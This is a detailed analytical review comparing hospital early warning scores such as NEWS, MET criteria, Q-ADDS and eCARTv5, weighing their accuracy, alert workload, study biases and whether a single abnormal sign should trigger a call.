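NEWS was best at predicting death, with an AUROC of 0.91, and worst at predicting cardiac arrest, at 0.78. At a threshold of 7, it flagged only 22% of the observations in the 24 hours before an arrest. Bell's standard criteria also flagged about 22%, but with two-thirds more false alarms. This is a poor result for both designs, since hospitals set up emergency teams largely to reach patients before their hearts stop.

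Of the observations followed by an event, 52% were followed by death, and the records include patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. An emergency call may do little for a patient whose death doctors expect, even if a score predicts it well. Smith and colleagues excluded patients with no observations in their last 24 hours, which should remove most of those on a recognised end-of-life pathway but not everyone with a do-not-resuscitate order. Expected deaths probably raise the overall AUROC of 0.88 somewhat. They don't explain all of NEWS's advantage, because it also predicted unplanned intensive care admission better, with a sensitivity of 49.9% against 38.0% for Bell's standard criteria at almost the same specificity.

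### Better limits close part of the gap

Cretikos, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *The objective medical emergency team activation criteria*, tested how much a hospital could gain by changing the limits. In seven Australian hospitals, they compared 450 patients who had a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or an unexpected death with 520 who didn't, matched for age, sex, hospital and ward. Four criteria together had a sensitivity of 49.1% and a specificity of 93.7%: a pulse above 140, a breathing rate above 36, a systolic pressure below 90 and a fall of more than two points on the Glasgow Coma Scale. Adding a threatened airway, seizures, slow breathing and a slow pulse raised the sensitivity only to 50.4%.

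The 44 sets in the Portsmouth comparison include the original and ten modified versions from this work. The original caught 31.4% of the observations before an event, with a specificity of 96.4%. One modified version caught 44.9% with a specificity of 95.6%, a large gain in sensitivity for a small increase in false alarms.

Interpolating between the published NEWS thresholds gives a sensitivity of about 50% at the specificity of the original MET criteria and 54% at that of the modified version. Better limits therefore cut the shortfall against NEWS from about 18 percentage points to 9. None of the other sets within the range of published thresholds came appreciably closer. A hospital with badly chosen MET limits could gain about as much by changing them as by then switching to NEWS.

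The positive predictive value of MET criteria never exceeded 16% with any of the limits Cretikos and colleagues tried. Smith and colleagues cite this as a weakness of MET criteria, but the positive predictive value of NEWS in Portsmouth was only 14% at a threshold of 7. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies counted events differently, though they suggest that most alerts will be false under either design.

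### How far to trust the Portsmouth result

The Portsmouth comparison may have put the MET criteria at a slight disadvantage. NEWS gives 3 points to a patient who responds only to voice, but Smith and colleagues treated a MET criterion for reduced consciousness as satisfied only if the patient responded just to pain or not at all. The records contain 20,096 observations of patients who responded only to voice, about twice as many as for those two categories combined. Smith and colleagues consider the chance negligible that a patient whose coma score has dropped by more than 3 points would still respond to voice. This seems less certain for a drop of more than 2 points, the typical criterion.

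NEWS also uses temperature and extra oxygen, which many of the 44 sets leave out, so some of its lead may come from these measurements rather than from adding up points.

The study tested both rules without staff worry as a trigger. Smith and colleagues reasoned that worry can trigger a call under both systems, so leaving it out should not favour either. This is reasonable if nurses worry about the same patients whichever rule they use. But a hospital with extreme single-sign limits probably relies more on worry, because worry can prompt a call for a patient who has several mildly abnormal signs but none beyond a limit. If so, the test left out a more important part of the MET rule than of NEWS.

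NEWS and its predecessor, ViEWS, also come from Portsmouth. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction model is nearly always more accurate where its developers built it. But they used later records and included surgical patients and whole hospital stays, whereas ViEWS was based only on medical patients in the assessment unit.

Several of the study's authors also had an interest in the result. Smith sat on the Royal College of Physicians group that developed NEWS, and Prytherch helped the College to validate it. Three of the seven authors worked for the hospital trust, which received royalties from VitalPAC, the software that nurses used to record the observations. Smith and two colleagues were unpaid advisers to VitalPAC's maker. Software that calculates scores is arguably worth more to hospitals that use an aggregate score. The study had no outside funding, and these interests don't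 show that its figures are wrong, but they make independent results more important than usual.

### Results from other hospitals

NEWS has also performed well against other points scores outside Portsmouth. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested five such scores on 1.5 million hospitalisations in two US states. NEWS was the best at identifying patients who would die or move to intensive care, and it needed the fewest alerts at every level of sensitivity. The study does not show how NEWS compares with single-parameter rules.

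In *Risk stratification of hospitalized patients on the wards* (2013), Churpek, Yuen and Edelson compared several rules, including the single-parameter criteria from the MERIT trial, using data from more than 59,000 ward admissions. Single-parameter systems were generally the least accurate and aggregate scores the most accurate. The Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (CART) performed best overall, with an AUROC of 0.78 for the combined outcome of cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. Churpek and colleagues had developed CART themselves, so this is another case of researchers finding that their own score was the most accurate.

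Tirkkonen, Olkkola and colleagues (2014), in *Medical emergency team activation*, compared NEWS with conventional MET criteria on general wards after adjusting for other differences between patients. Smith and colleagues report that high NEWS values were associated with serious adverse events in hospital and with higher mortality, whereas meeting the MET criteria was associated with neither. They also take the study as evidence that NEWS detects deterioration earlier. The lack of association between extreme vital signs and death is surprising, but a real association may have been hard to detect because few patients have such signs at any one time.

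The University of York's *Impact of early warning systems on patient outcomes*, a bulletin for NHS hospitals based on systematic reviews, concludes that scores like NEWS appear to identify deteriorating patients better than single-parameter systems. However, it describes much of the evidence on early warning systems as poor.

### AUROC and rules with one cut-off

Many of these comparisons use the AUROC, which puts a single-parameter rule at a disadvantage. A score of 0 to 20 can rank patients finely, but a yes-or-no rule sorts them into only two groups. All the patients in a group are tied, so for a rule with a single cut-off the AUROC works out as

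AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2

Bell's standard criteria therefore have an AUROC of (0.424 + 0.953) ÷ 2, or 0.69, while the full NEWS has 0.88. But a hospital that calls the emergency team at a NEWS of 6 or more is also using a yes-or-no rule, and that rule has an AUROC of only 0.76. Reducing NEWS to a yes-or-no rule accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.19 difference between Bell's criteria and the full score. The remaining 0.07 is the difference in detection from the matched comparison.

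The extra 0.12 is useful to a hospital that wants graded responses, but it doesn't mean the score is a better rule for when to make one particular call.

In records from five US hospitals for 2008 to 2013, Between the Flags, the single-parameter system of New South Wales, had an AUROC of 0.663, compared with 0.698 for MEWS and 0.718 for NEWS. Despite its higher AUROC, NEWS caught no more adverse events than Between the Flags at matching specificity. This held for the red zone, whose specificity of 95.0% corresponded to a NEWS threshold of 5, and for the yellow zone, whose specificity of only 27.5% corresponded to a threshold of 2.

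This result conflicts with the one from Portsmouth, where NEWS did better than all 44 sets at a similar specificity. The hospitals, patients and limits all differed. The conflict is at least a reason not to treat the Portsmouth advantage of 9 points or more as a fixed property of the two designs.

A comparison that used the same signs and limits for both designs would be more informative. *Cardiorespiratory dynamics measured from continuous ECG monitoring improves detection of deterioration* comes close to this, with an AUROC of 0.652 for the full NEWS and 0.569 for an extreme score on any one of its components. Aggregate scores also did better in most other studies. However, the single-component rule had only one cut-off, so its lower AUROC again reflects both a real difference in detection and the reduction caused by giving a yes-or-no answer.

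### Emergency patients in Oslo

The most favourable evidence for a single-parameter rule comes from an emergency department. Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues (2020), in *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, studied 1,586 adults at Oslo University Hospital who were already in its two most urgent medical categories. The hospital's single-parameter criteria are extreme and include a breathing rate below 8 or above 40, an oxygen saturation below 85%, a pulse below 35 or above 130, and a coma score below 9.

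The table gives the AUROC of each rule for three outcomes. "Critical care" means the patient received a treatment such as intubation or drugs to support blood pressure while still in the emergency department.

| Rule | Death in hospital or within 30 days | Admission to intensive care | Critical care in the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEWS2 | 0.686 | 0.716 | 0.756 |
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 0.624 | 0.651 | 0.680 |
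| NEWS2 of 5 or more | 0.622 | 0.666 | 0.687 |
| Hospital's single-parameter criteria | 0.568 | 0.651 | 0.685 |

Every yes-or-no rule scored below 0.7. NEWS2 predicted death better than the single-parameter criteria did, but the criteria did not differ significantly from NEWS2 at any threshold tested in predicting intensive care or critical care. Engebretsen and colleagues consider critical care the most useful outcome because an alert in an emergency department is meant to bring immediate treatment.

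After adjusting for age, other illnesses and whether the emergency team had attended, the study found that meeting the hospital's criteria multiplied the odds of critical care by 3.3. Meeting a NEWS2 threshold multiplied them by 2.3 to 2.6, depending on which of the four thresholds was used. The confidence intervals overlap, and the statistical model behind the 3.3 figure failed its test of fit, so this isn't strong evidence that the single-parameter rule was better.

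The hospital's rule probably also influenced the outcome. Staff used it, along with symptoms and clinical concern, to put patients in the top category. Those patients went to a resuscitation room where a specialist team was ready to give critical care. A patient who met the rule was therefore more likely to receive the treatments that the study used as evidence that the rule was right. Adjusting for the team's attendance reduces this problem in the odds ratios but not in the AUROCs in the table.

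The choice of patients made the task harder for every rule. The study included all patients in the top category but only one in five from the next, and it left out everyone less urgent. Scores most easily separate the very sick from the mostly well, and few mostly well patients remained. The systematic review *The effectiveness of physiologically based early warning or track and trigger systems* includes studies of unselected emergency patients in which scores predicted death in hospital with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.90. AUROCs are much lower when staff have already picked out the sickest patients. *Predictive powers of the Modified Early Warning Score and the National Early Warning Score* reports that NEWS had an AUROC of only 0.60 for death within 28 days among ward patients for whom someone had already called the emergency team.

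Missing readings were also a problem in the Oslo study, which excluded more than 40% of its 2,720 eligible patients, mostly because staff had not recorded everything that NEWS2 needs. The coma score, breathing rate and temperature were missing most often. Engebretsen and colleagues found no significant differences in age, sex, other illnesses or critical care between included and excluded patients. Still, the hospital could often have applied its own criteria to patients whose readings were too incomplete for a full NEWS2.

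The single-parameter rule may have done well here because, as Engebretsen and colleagues suggest, many of their patients had trouble in only one organ, which limits the number of NEWS2 points but can still require critical care. Acute poisoning brought in 14% of the patients. Someone who has taken an overdose may be deeply unconscious with otherwise normal signs, which gives a NEWS2 total of 3, yet may need a breathing tube within minutes. Statistical theory favours the "any one" rule in this situation. With good treatment such patients nearly always recover (only 2 of the 222 died), so a study that counted only deaths would miss nearly all of them.

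### Maternity patients in Chicago

Arnolds, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection*, tested six rules on 19,611 women in maternity wards at the University of Chicago. One was the Maternal Early Warning Criteria, a single-parameter rule that triggers when any one value passes its limit. Its AUROC for death or transfer to intensive care was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for NEWS.

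This near-tie is quite a good result for the maternal criteria, given the penalty for a single cut-off. They had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 89%, which average to the reported AUROC of 0.71. NEWS with a threshold of 4 had a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 92%, which would give it an AUROC of about 0.68 as a yes-or-no rule. Arnolds and colleagues conclude that a maternity ward already using the maternal criteria would probably lose accuracy by switching to NEWS.

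The limits set for each vital sign probably matter more here than whether the rule is single-parameter or aggregate. Pregnancy changes the normal range of several vital signs, and the maternal criteria, unlike NEWS, allow for this. Another maternity rule, the modified early obstetric warning system, triggers a call for one very abnormal sign or two mildly abnormal ones. It did slightly better than both the maternal criteria and NEWS, at 0.74.

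For some conditions, a single vital sign can be a better predictor than an aggregate score. Heart rate alone predicted new infections with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for NEWS, and the other scores also did worse than heart rate.

All the figures for deterioration rest on only 43 women, three of whom died. The confidence interval for NEWS, 0.70 to 0.75, was calculated from individual observations, many of them repeated readings from the same women. The real uncertainty is probably much larger, and a difference of 0.01 means very little.

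### How treatment distorts the records

When a call prevents a bad outcome, that outcome never appears in the records, so a rule can look less accurate because it works. Suppose 100 patients are heading for a cardiac arrest and the hospital's rule triggers a call for 50 of them. The team prevents 30 of those 50 arrests. The records then contain 70 arrests, 20 of which followed a call, so the rule's sensitivity appears to be 29% when it was 50%.

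Suppose a researcher tests a second rule on the same records. It would also have triggered a call for 50 of the 100 patients, spread evenly between those the first rule caught and those it missed. It would have triggered a call for 35 of the 70 patients with recorded arrests, so its measured sensitivity is still 50%. The second rule, which nobody used, therefore looks much better than the first, although the two are equally good.

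Bias can also make a score look more accurate than it is. Studies usually count a move to intensive care as a bad outcome, but doctors decide whether to move a patient, partly because of the alert. If a doctor moves a patient because of a high score, the study counts the score as a correct prediction even if the patient would have recovered on the ward. This matters because moves to intensive care often make up most of the events. In the Chicago maternity study they were 40 of the 43. The share was smaller in Portsmouth, where the event was a move to intensive care for about 37% of the observations that came before an event.

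Which bias is larger will differ from hospital to hospital, and records alone can't settle it. A comparison is more convincing if it holds in hospitals that act on different rules, and for outcomes such as death that don't depend on a doctor's decision. The advantage of NEWS holds fairly well for such outcomes, at least in Portsmouth and Oslo. There is less evidence that it holds in hospitals that act on different rules, and the matched comparison with Between the Flags is evidence against it.

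### Scores built by machine learning

When a computer calculates the score, the rule no longer has to be simple enough for a nurse to work out by hand. The best-studied alternative is eCART, the electronic Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score, whose fifth version uses 97 inputs, including laboratory results, age and recent trends. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

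*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) tested eCARTv5 on 1.77 million admissions to 21 US hospitals. For predicting death on the ward or a move to intensive care within 24 hours, eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for MEWS. In a further 205,946 admissions, with eCARTv5 running in real time, the figures were almost the same, at 0.828, 0.767 and 0.709.

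At the threshold for high risk, eCARTv5 had a sensitivity of 38.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.2%, compared with 28.0% and 9.9% for NEWS at a threshold of 7. eCARTv5 was better on both measures, but about six in seven of its alerts were still false alarms.

Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on 362,926 admissions to seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. They set each score's threshold to give nearly the same specificity as a NEWS of 7. The table counts admissions instead of observations, and "caught" means the score passed its threshold at some point before the patient deteriorated.

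| Score | AUROC | Admissions with an alert | Deteriorations caught (of 16,693) | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 (76%) | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 (67%) | 8 hours |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 (65%) | 5 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 (54%) | 1 hour |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 (47%) | under 1 hour |

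The sixth score, NEWS2, had almost the same AUROC as NEWS. The Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index are commercial AI scores, and Epic's is the most widely available in the United States. At these thresholds, both detected fewer deteriorations than NEWS, which can be calculated by hand. They also alerted on fewer patients, so stricter thresholds explain part of the gap, but Edelson and colleagues found no threshold at which Epic's score offered a better trade-off than NEWS.

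NEWS appears much more sensitive when measured per admission than per observation. At a threshold of 7, it caught 67% of the patients who deteriorated, but only 31.5% of the observations in the 24 hours before deterioration triggered an alert. Each patient is observed many times, and one alert is enough if somebody responds. Repeated observations also create more chances for false alerts, and NEWS alerted during 14% of all admissions although only 1.8% of observations triggered an alert.

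NEWS had an AUROC of 0.88 in Portsmouth, 0.829 at Yale and 0.766 across the 21 hospitals, although its points table was the same each time. Edelson and colleagues sampled one observation per admission, which they say gives higher figures than using every observation. The outcomes also differed, and one of the health systems in the 2025 study often lacked breathing-rate data. AUROCs from different studies therefore can't show which score is better, and a new score needs to be compared with NEWS on the same records.

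eCARTv5 has ranked first in every such test so far, but its developers ran the tests. Both studies include an author from AgileMD, which obtained US regulatory clearance for eCART. Clinicians at Yale could see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study, and their responses may have changed the outcomes. The ranking was similar in hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which is some reassurance.

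Neither study included a single-parameter rule, but a model made of decision trees can combine the two designs, because one branch can respond to a single extreme reading while others respond to several mild changes together. The most important input to eCARTv5 is the patient's highest breathing rate over the previous 24 hours. NEWS uses only the current rate, so a patient whose rate falls from 32 breaths a minute in the morning to 18 at the evening round scores 0 for breathing at that round.

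## Adding a single-sign trigger to a summed score

A paper chart can also combine the two designs, as NEWS does by triggering a call when any one sign scores 3, whatever the total. In hospital records, this second trigger adds many calls but finds few patients whom the total would have missed. A single-sign trigger with more extreme limits looks like a better design, although researchers have tested it only on old records.

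### Why a single score of 3 became a trigger

The working party chose the trigger on clinical judgement and had no data showing that a single 3 was as dangerous as a high total. *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) describes the decision as a "pragmatic, consensus view". The developers of ViEWS, the score on which NEWS was based, had chosen its points so that the total would predict death within 24 hours, not so that 3 points for one sign would mean more danger than 3 points spread across two or three signs.

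There are good clinical reasons to have some kind of single-sign trigger. Very low blood pressure or very fast breathing can mean that a patient is about to die, and Jarvis and colleagues agree that it would be wrong not to call for help. A single-sign trigger also works when a nurse hasn't recorded the other signs.

But in 2012 the College went further and gave a score of 3 on a single parameter the same response as a total of 5 or 6. That makes sense only if the two carry a similar risk, which researchers can test using hospital records.

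### What the extra calls find

Jarvis and colleagues in Portsmouth, who also tested the stripped-down scores, used 942,887 observation sets from 45,678 hospital stays in 2010 and 2011. They looked for death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. As in the comparison of NEWS with MET criteria, they drew 10,000 random samples, each with one observation set from every stay. The table gives the odds of any of these events relative to the odds at a total score of 5.

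| NEWS total | Includes a single 3? | Odds compared with a total of 5 (95% interval) | Response in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | either | 1.00 (0.79–1.22) | Urgent review |
| 4 | yes | 0.54 (0.32–0.79) | Urgent review |
| 4 | no | 0.41 (0.27–0.55) | Nurse assesses |
| 3 | yes | 0.25 (0.14–0.37) | Urgent review |
| 3 | no | 0.20 (0.14–0.27) | Nurse assesses |

A total of 5 carried about four times the risk of a total of 3 that came from one sign, yet both led to an urgent review. Each extra point on the total roughly doubled the risk. At the same total, having one sign that scored 3 raised the odds by only a quarter to a third, which was not statistically significant. A total of 4 spread over several signs was, if anything, more dangerous than a 3 in one sign, but only the 3 in one sign led to a review by a doctor.

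The extra trigger would also have been expensive. Calling at a total of 5 or more meant 220 escalations a day, and adding the single 3 raised this to 307, an increase of 40%. The number of patients with an event for whom at least one call would have come in the preceding 24 hours rose from 2.99 to 3.08 a day, or 3%. That is nearly 1,000 extra calls for each extra patient detected, compared with about 74 calls per patient for the total alone. Many of the extra calls would be repeats about the same patient, so the number of separate problems for a doctor to look at would be smaller. (The paper gives the study period as 488 days, but its dates span only about 398, so the percentages are safer to rely on than the daily counts.)

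A hospital might also reasonably see more benefit than the 3% figure suggests. The total alone gave warning of 93.6% of the patients who had an event. Adding the single 3 raised this to 96.3%, so it caught about two-fifths of the patients the total missed, or roughly one every 11 days. The records can't show how many of them an earlier visit would have helped.

A single 3 with a low total is a weak signal. In the random samples, the extra trigger fired on a further 3.8% of observations and picked up a further 4.7% of those followed by an event. A patient in this group was only about 1.2 times as likely to have an event as the average patient. Because the average includes some very sick people, this risk is still higher than for someone with normal readings, but it is well below the level of an emergency.

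The number of extra alarms for each additional event detected probably depends a good deal on the ward. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* examined a score for frail older patients on a 24-bed ward. Adding a trigger for any single sign scoring 3 to a total-score threshold of 5 detected about one more event every ten days and produced about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false. The extra alarms per additional event were far fewer than in Portsmouth. The two studies counted events differently, and frail patients on an acute ward are likely to deteriorate more often.

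Single signs can account for much of the workload. A 2021 audit of 262 calls attributed 64.1% of them to a single parameter. In Jarvis and colleagues' projection, a score of 3 on a single parameter accounted for only 28% of escalations, but they counted only those where the total score was below 5. The audit figure measures how often single signs prompt a call, not how often those patients needed one.

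### Reasons to doubt the Portsmouth figures

At the time of the study, the Portsmouth hospital required staff to escalate only at a NEWS of 6 or more. It had no rule for a score of 3 on a single sign, which is helpful because a formal response to that trigger could have prevented some of the events the study was counting.

But staff could still call when they were worried, and Jarvis and colleagues suspect that one very abnormal reading worries them more than several slightly abnormal ones. Trouble in one organ is also easier to recognise and treat. If patients with a single 3 got more help for either reason, their recorded risk would be too low, and the trigger would look less useful than it is.

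The authors also had some stake in the summed score, because several of them had developed ViEWS. But one of them, Smith, had sat on the working party that chose the single-3 trigger, so he was criticising his own group's decision.

A more basic limitation is that the study treated all scores of 3 for a given sign alike. A breathing rate of 25 scores the same as one of 45 but is presumably much more common. The group's modest average risk is therefore weak evidence about the few patients with the most extreme readings, whom the working party had in mind.

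A temperature of 35.0°C or below carried a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than a total score of 5. No other single sign scoring 3 carried a significantly higher risk of any outcome than a total of 5. A reduced level of consciousness may have been more dangerous, but the numbers were too small to tell.

### Setting the single limits further out

Jarvis and colleagues suggest that hospitals keep a single-sign trigger alongside the total score, but with more extreme limits than those that now score 3. Hospitals could set each limit at the reading where the risk matches that of a total of 5. The breathing limit would then be somewhere above 25 breaths per minute, while the temperature limit might hardly change. Staff would then call a doctor at about the same level of risk under either rule.

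More extreme limits would also hold down the extra false alarms that come from running two rules at once.

The Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System (Q-ADDS) already combines the two rules. It adds up points but also calls the medical emergency team when any one sign enters an extreme zone, which is purple on the chart. It scores how much oxygen a patient needs, whereas NEWS records only whether the patient is receiving any. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes a version in which the electronic record calculates the score automatically and also uses new or increased agitation.

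*Predicting clinical deterioration with Q-ADDS compared to NEWS, Between the Flags* (Campbell, Conway and colleagues, 2020) tested NEWS with and without a trigger for a score of 3 on any single vital sign, using 224,912 admissions to the University of Chicago's hospital. It also tested Between the Flags. An event was death on the ward or direct transfer from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours.

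| Rule | Response | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observation sets with an alert | Hospital stays with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-ADDS of 4 or more | Ward doctor | 47% | 86% | 14% | 47% |
| NEWS of 5 or more | Ward doctor | 44% | 88% | 12% | 44% |
| NEWS of 5 or more, or a single 3 | Ward doctor | 49% | 84% | 16% | 58% |
| Between the Flags, yellow zone | Ward doctor | 66% | 56% | 44% | 91% |
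| Q-ADDS of 6 or more | Senior ward doctor | 26% | 96% | about 4% | 20% |
| Q-ADDS of 8 or more, or one sign in the purple zone | Emergency team | 14% | 99% | 1.4% | 10% |
| NEWS of 7 or more | Emergency team | 24% | 97% | 3.5% | 19% |
| Between the Flags, red zone | Emergency team | 19% | 96% | 4.1% | 27% |

The paper's abstract and text give different alert rates for a Q-ADDS of 6, and "about 4%" is the value that fits the other results. The abstract's AUROCs also differ slightly from those in the results table, which are 0.73 for NEWS with or without the single 3, 0.72 for Q-ADDS and 0.64 for Between the Flags.

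The results for the single 3 are very close to those from Portsmouth. Adding it to NEWS raised alerts by 38% and sensitivity by 5 percentage points. The extra alerts fell on 4% to 5% of observation sets, so a patient with a single 3 and a low total again had about the average risk of an event. This is useful confirmation because the hospital was in another country and most of the researchers had no part in developing NEWS.

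Campbell and colleagues also tried lowering the Q-ADDS emergency limit for systolic pressure from 90 to 80 mmHg. This cut emergency team alerts by 45%, and the share of hospital stays with such an alert fell from 18% to 10%. Sensitivity fell from 17% to 14%, so the rule would miss about a sixth of the observations it had correctly flagged.

That seems a good trade-off for systolic pressure. Campbell and colleagues cite earlier work in which low systolic pressure prompted about 30% of emergency team calls, usually with no other abnormal sign. Fewer than 4% of those calls led to intensive care or to treatment beyond what a ward could give. With the lower limit, a patient at 85 mmHg would still get a team call if other signs were abnormal enough or a clinician was worried.

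Raising the limit for fast breathing from 30 to 36 made almost no difference to the number of alerts or to sensitivity. Patients who breathe that fast may usually have other abnormal signs that trigger a call anyway. A hospital therefore needs to set the limit for each sign separately rather than widen them all by the same amount.

### Is Q-ADDS more accurate than NEWS?

Q-ADDS produced less than half as many emergency alerts as NEWS in Chicago, and 12.4% of them came before an event, compared with 8.4% for NEWS. Most of this difference probably reflects Q-ADDS's stricter threshold, since any reasonable score has a higher positive predictive value at a stricter threshold. Q-ADDS also caught fewer events, 14% compared with 24%. A Q-ADDS of 6 had almost the same sensitivity, specificity and share of stays with an alert as a NEWS of 7. The main difference at these scores is that Queensland sends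 a senior ward doctor, while NEWS calls for a team with critical care skills.

Campbell and colleagues argue that the low sensitivity matters less because negative predictive value hardly changed. Negative predictive value is the share of observations without an alert that were not followed by an event, and it was between 99.1% and 99.3% for every system compared. But only about 1.2% of observations were followed by an event, so a rule that never fired would have had a negative predictive value of nearly 99%. This measure therefore can't show whether missing more events is acceptable.

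In *International study validates Queensland's deterioration tools* (2020), Clinical Excellence Queensland, which had paid for the analysis, presented the study as proof that Q-ADDS is valid. The study is reasonably good evidence that Q-ADDS ranks patients about as accurately as NEWS. It does not show that sending the emergency team less often is safe, and Campbell and colleagues say that this needs further research.

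Van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools*, which compared the systems on 683,617 admissions to 11 Australian hospitals. NEWS2 had an AUROC 1.6% higher than Q-ADDS and 28% higher than Between the Flags. Q-ADDS had the best positive predictive value at each alert level. Depending on the level, it produced 1.0 to 3.8 alerts per 100 patient days, compared with 1.9 to 5.5 for NEWS2 and 4.1 to 18 for Between the Flags.

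Between the Flags did poorly in both studies. Having only a few levels lowers its AUROC, but in Chicago its red zone also had lower sensitivity and slightly lower specificity than a NEWS of 7. This conflicts with the earlier comparison in five US hospitals, where NEWS caught no more events at a matching specificity. It is therefore hard to say how much worse a hospital would do with single-sign limits alone, though the yellow zone clearly creates a heavy workload in all of these records.

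### Graded and all-or-none responses

Whether a single 3 should trigger a call depends on who has to come. A response is worth making when

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of an event, *B* is the benefit of responding early if an event is coming, and *C* is the cost of the response. Suppose a total of 5 only just justifies an urgent visit from a doctor. A total of 3 from one sign carries about a quarter of the risk, so it would justify a response that costs about a quarter as much, if early help does the same amount of good in both cases. It might do more good for the patient with one abnormal sign, because the problem is easier to identify and treat.

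In an all-or-none system, as with typical MET criteria, crossing any limit brings the whole team, so the limits must be extreme. A patient just short of them gets nothing extra unless someone is worried. Graded responses let a hospital set less extreme limits for responses that need fewer resources.

Jarvis and colleagues suggest a less demanding response to a single 3, which is to observe the patient more often without calling a doctor. Switching from observations every four to six hours to hourly ones means doing four to six times as many. Jarvis and colleagues point out that observations interrupt sleep and meals and take nurses away from other patients. More observations also create more chances for a false alarm.

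In 2017 the Royal College of Physicians moved a score of 3 in a single parameter to its own tier, but this reduced the response only a little. *Chart 4* (2017) still requires a review by the patient's own medical team and hourly observations by nurses, so most of the extra work that Jarvis and colleagues objected to remains.

Q-ADDS has more levels of response than NEWS. A score of 4 or 5 triggers a call to a ward doctor, 6 or 7 to a more senior one, and 8 or a purple-zone reading to the emergency team. Campbell and colleagues see this as a way to have experienced ward doctors deal with problems before critical care staff have to. But the call to the emergency team comes later. In Chicago, the median time from the first emergency-level alert to the event was 20 hours for Q-ADDS, compared with 36 for NEWS and Between the Flags, although the Q-ADDS alert for a senior doctor came 31 hours before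 the event. Campbell and colleagues doubt that critical care staff add much if called more than 12 to 24 hours before an event, but they found no evidence on the best timing.

More response levels don't help if the lowest one is too easy to reach. Between the Flags has a graded response, but its yellow zone would have triggered a ward review during 91% of stays in Chicago. When nearly every patient qualifies for review, the alert does very little to help the doctor decide whom to see first.

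### Ignoring a single 3

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs US government hospitals for veterans, went further than the College. Under its version of NEWS, a total of 0 to 4 counts as low risk, and a score of 3 in one sign should not by itself lead to treatment or even to more frequent observations (Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues, 2025, *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system*). Patient A, with a breathing rate of 32 and everything else normal, would get no extra attention under this rule unless staff were worried.

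Portsmouth and Chicago give some support for this policy for the average single score of 3. It is harder to defend for the most extreme readings, because under this rule no reading of one sign is enough by itself, even a breathing rate of 45.

Gazmuri and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. Their federal hospital in North Chicago calls its rapid response team for any one of 14 warning signs, and an intensive care nurse and doctor reach the patient within 10 minutes. They reviewed 182 calls from July 2022 to August 2023. Only 10 of those patients would have reached a NEWS of 7, and 158 would have scored 4 or less. Yet 46 of the 58 patients who went to intensive care had a NEWS in the low-risk range.

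These figures overstate the case against NEWS. Gazmuri and colleagues appear to have given points only for the signs that prompted each call, which would make many NEWS totals too low. They also included only patients who had met their own rule, so the study left out anyone whom NEWS would have flagged but their rule missed. The team that answered the call also decided who went to intensive care.

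They also report 0.8 cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions, below the range of 1.4 to 11.8 in a study of 101 veterans' hospitals. But that rate is based on only three arrests in 3,554 admissions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.5 per 1,000. The hospitals may also have had very different patients.

Nearly half of the signs that prompted calls in the study had no equivalent in NEWS. The second most common was "condition of concern", which is close to the worry criterion in other systems. Part of what Gazmuri and colleagues credit to single-sign calling may therefore come from a longer list of signs and a fast response.

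### The change in NICE's sepsis guidance

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, has moved towards using the total score but kept a role for a score of 3 on a single sign. Its 2016 sepsis guideline graded patients by individual criteria, so one high-risk finding was enough to put someone at high risk. In January 2024, NICE switched to NEWS2 for people aged 16 or over in hospitals, ambulances and acute mental health units. Patient Safety Learning's *Suspected sepsis* notes that the change covers the patients and settings NEWS2 is meant for, which excludes anyone who is or has recently been pregnant.

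The individual criteria still apply in the community and in prisons and other custodial settings. According to NICE's *Evaluating risk*, a person there with suspected sepsis is at high risk if they meet any one of several criteria, including a breathing rate of 25 or more, a pulse above 130 or a systolic pressure of 90 or less. These are also the thresholds at which NEWS2 gives a reading 3 points. The same reading can therefore lead to a different risk grade depending on where the patient is.

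Suppose that patients A and B from the first section both have suspected sepsis. In the community, patient A's breathing rate of 32 puts them at high risk, while patient B's breathing rate of 22 and pulse of 112 count only as "moderate to high" risk. In hospital the order reverses, because patient B's total of 7 means high risk and patient A's total of 3 initially means low risk. The grade affects care because NICE wants staff to recalculate the score every 30 minutes for a high-risk patient but only every four to six hours for a low-risk one.

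Patient A also gets a high-priority review because one sign has scored 3. A clinician who is competent in acute illness must decide whether the current infection probably caused that score. If it did, NICE's *Suspected sepsis* (2025), a flowchart for hospital and ambulance staff, tells them to raise the risk by at least one level. Patient A would then be at moderate risk or higher. If a patient with a total of 5 or 6 has the same finding, NICE wants staff to manage them as high risk.

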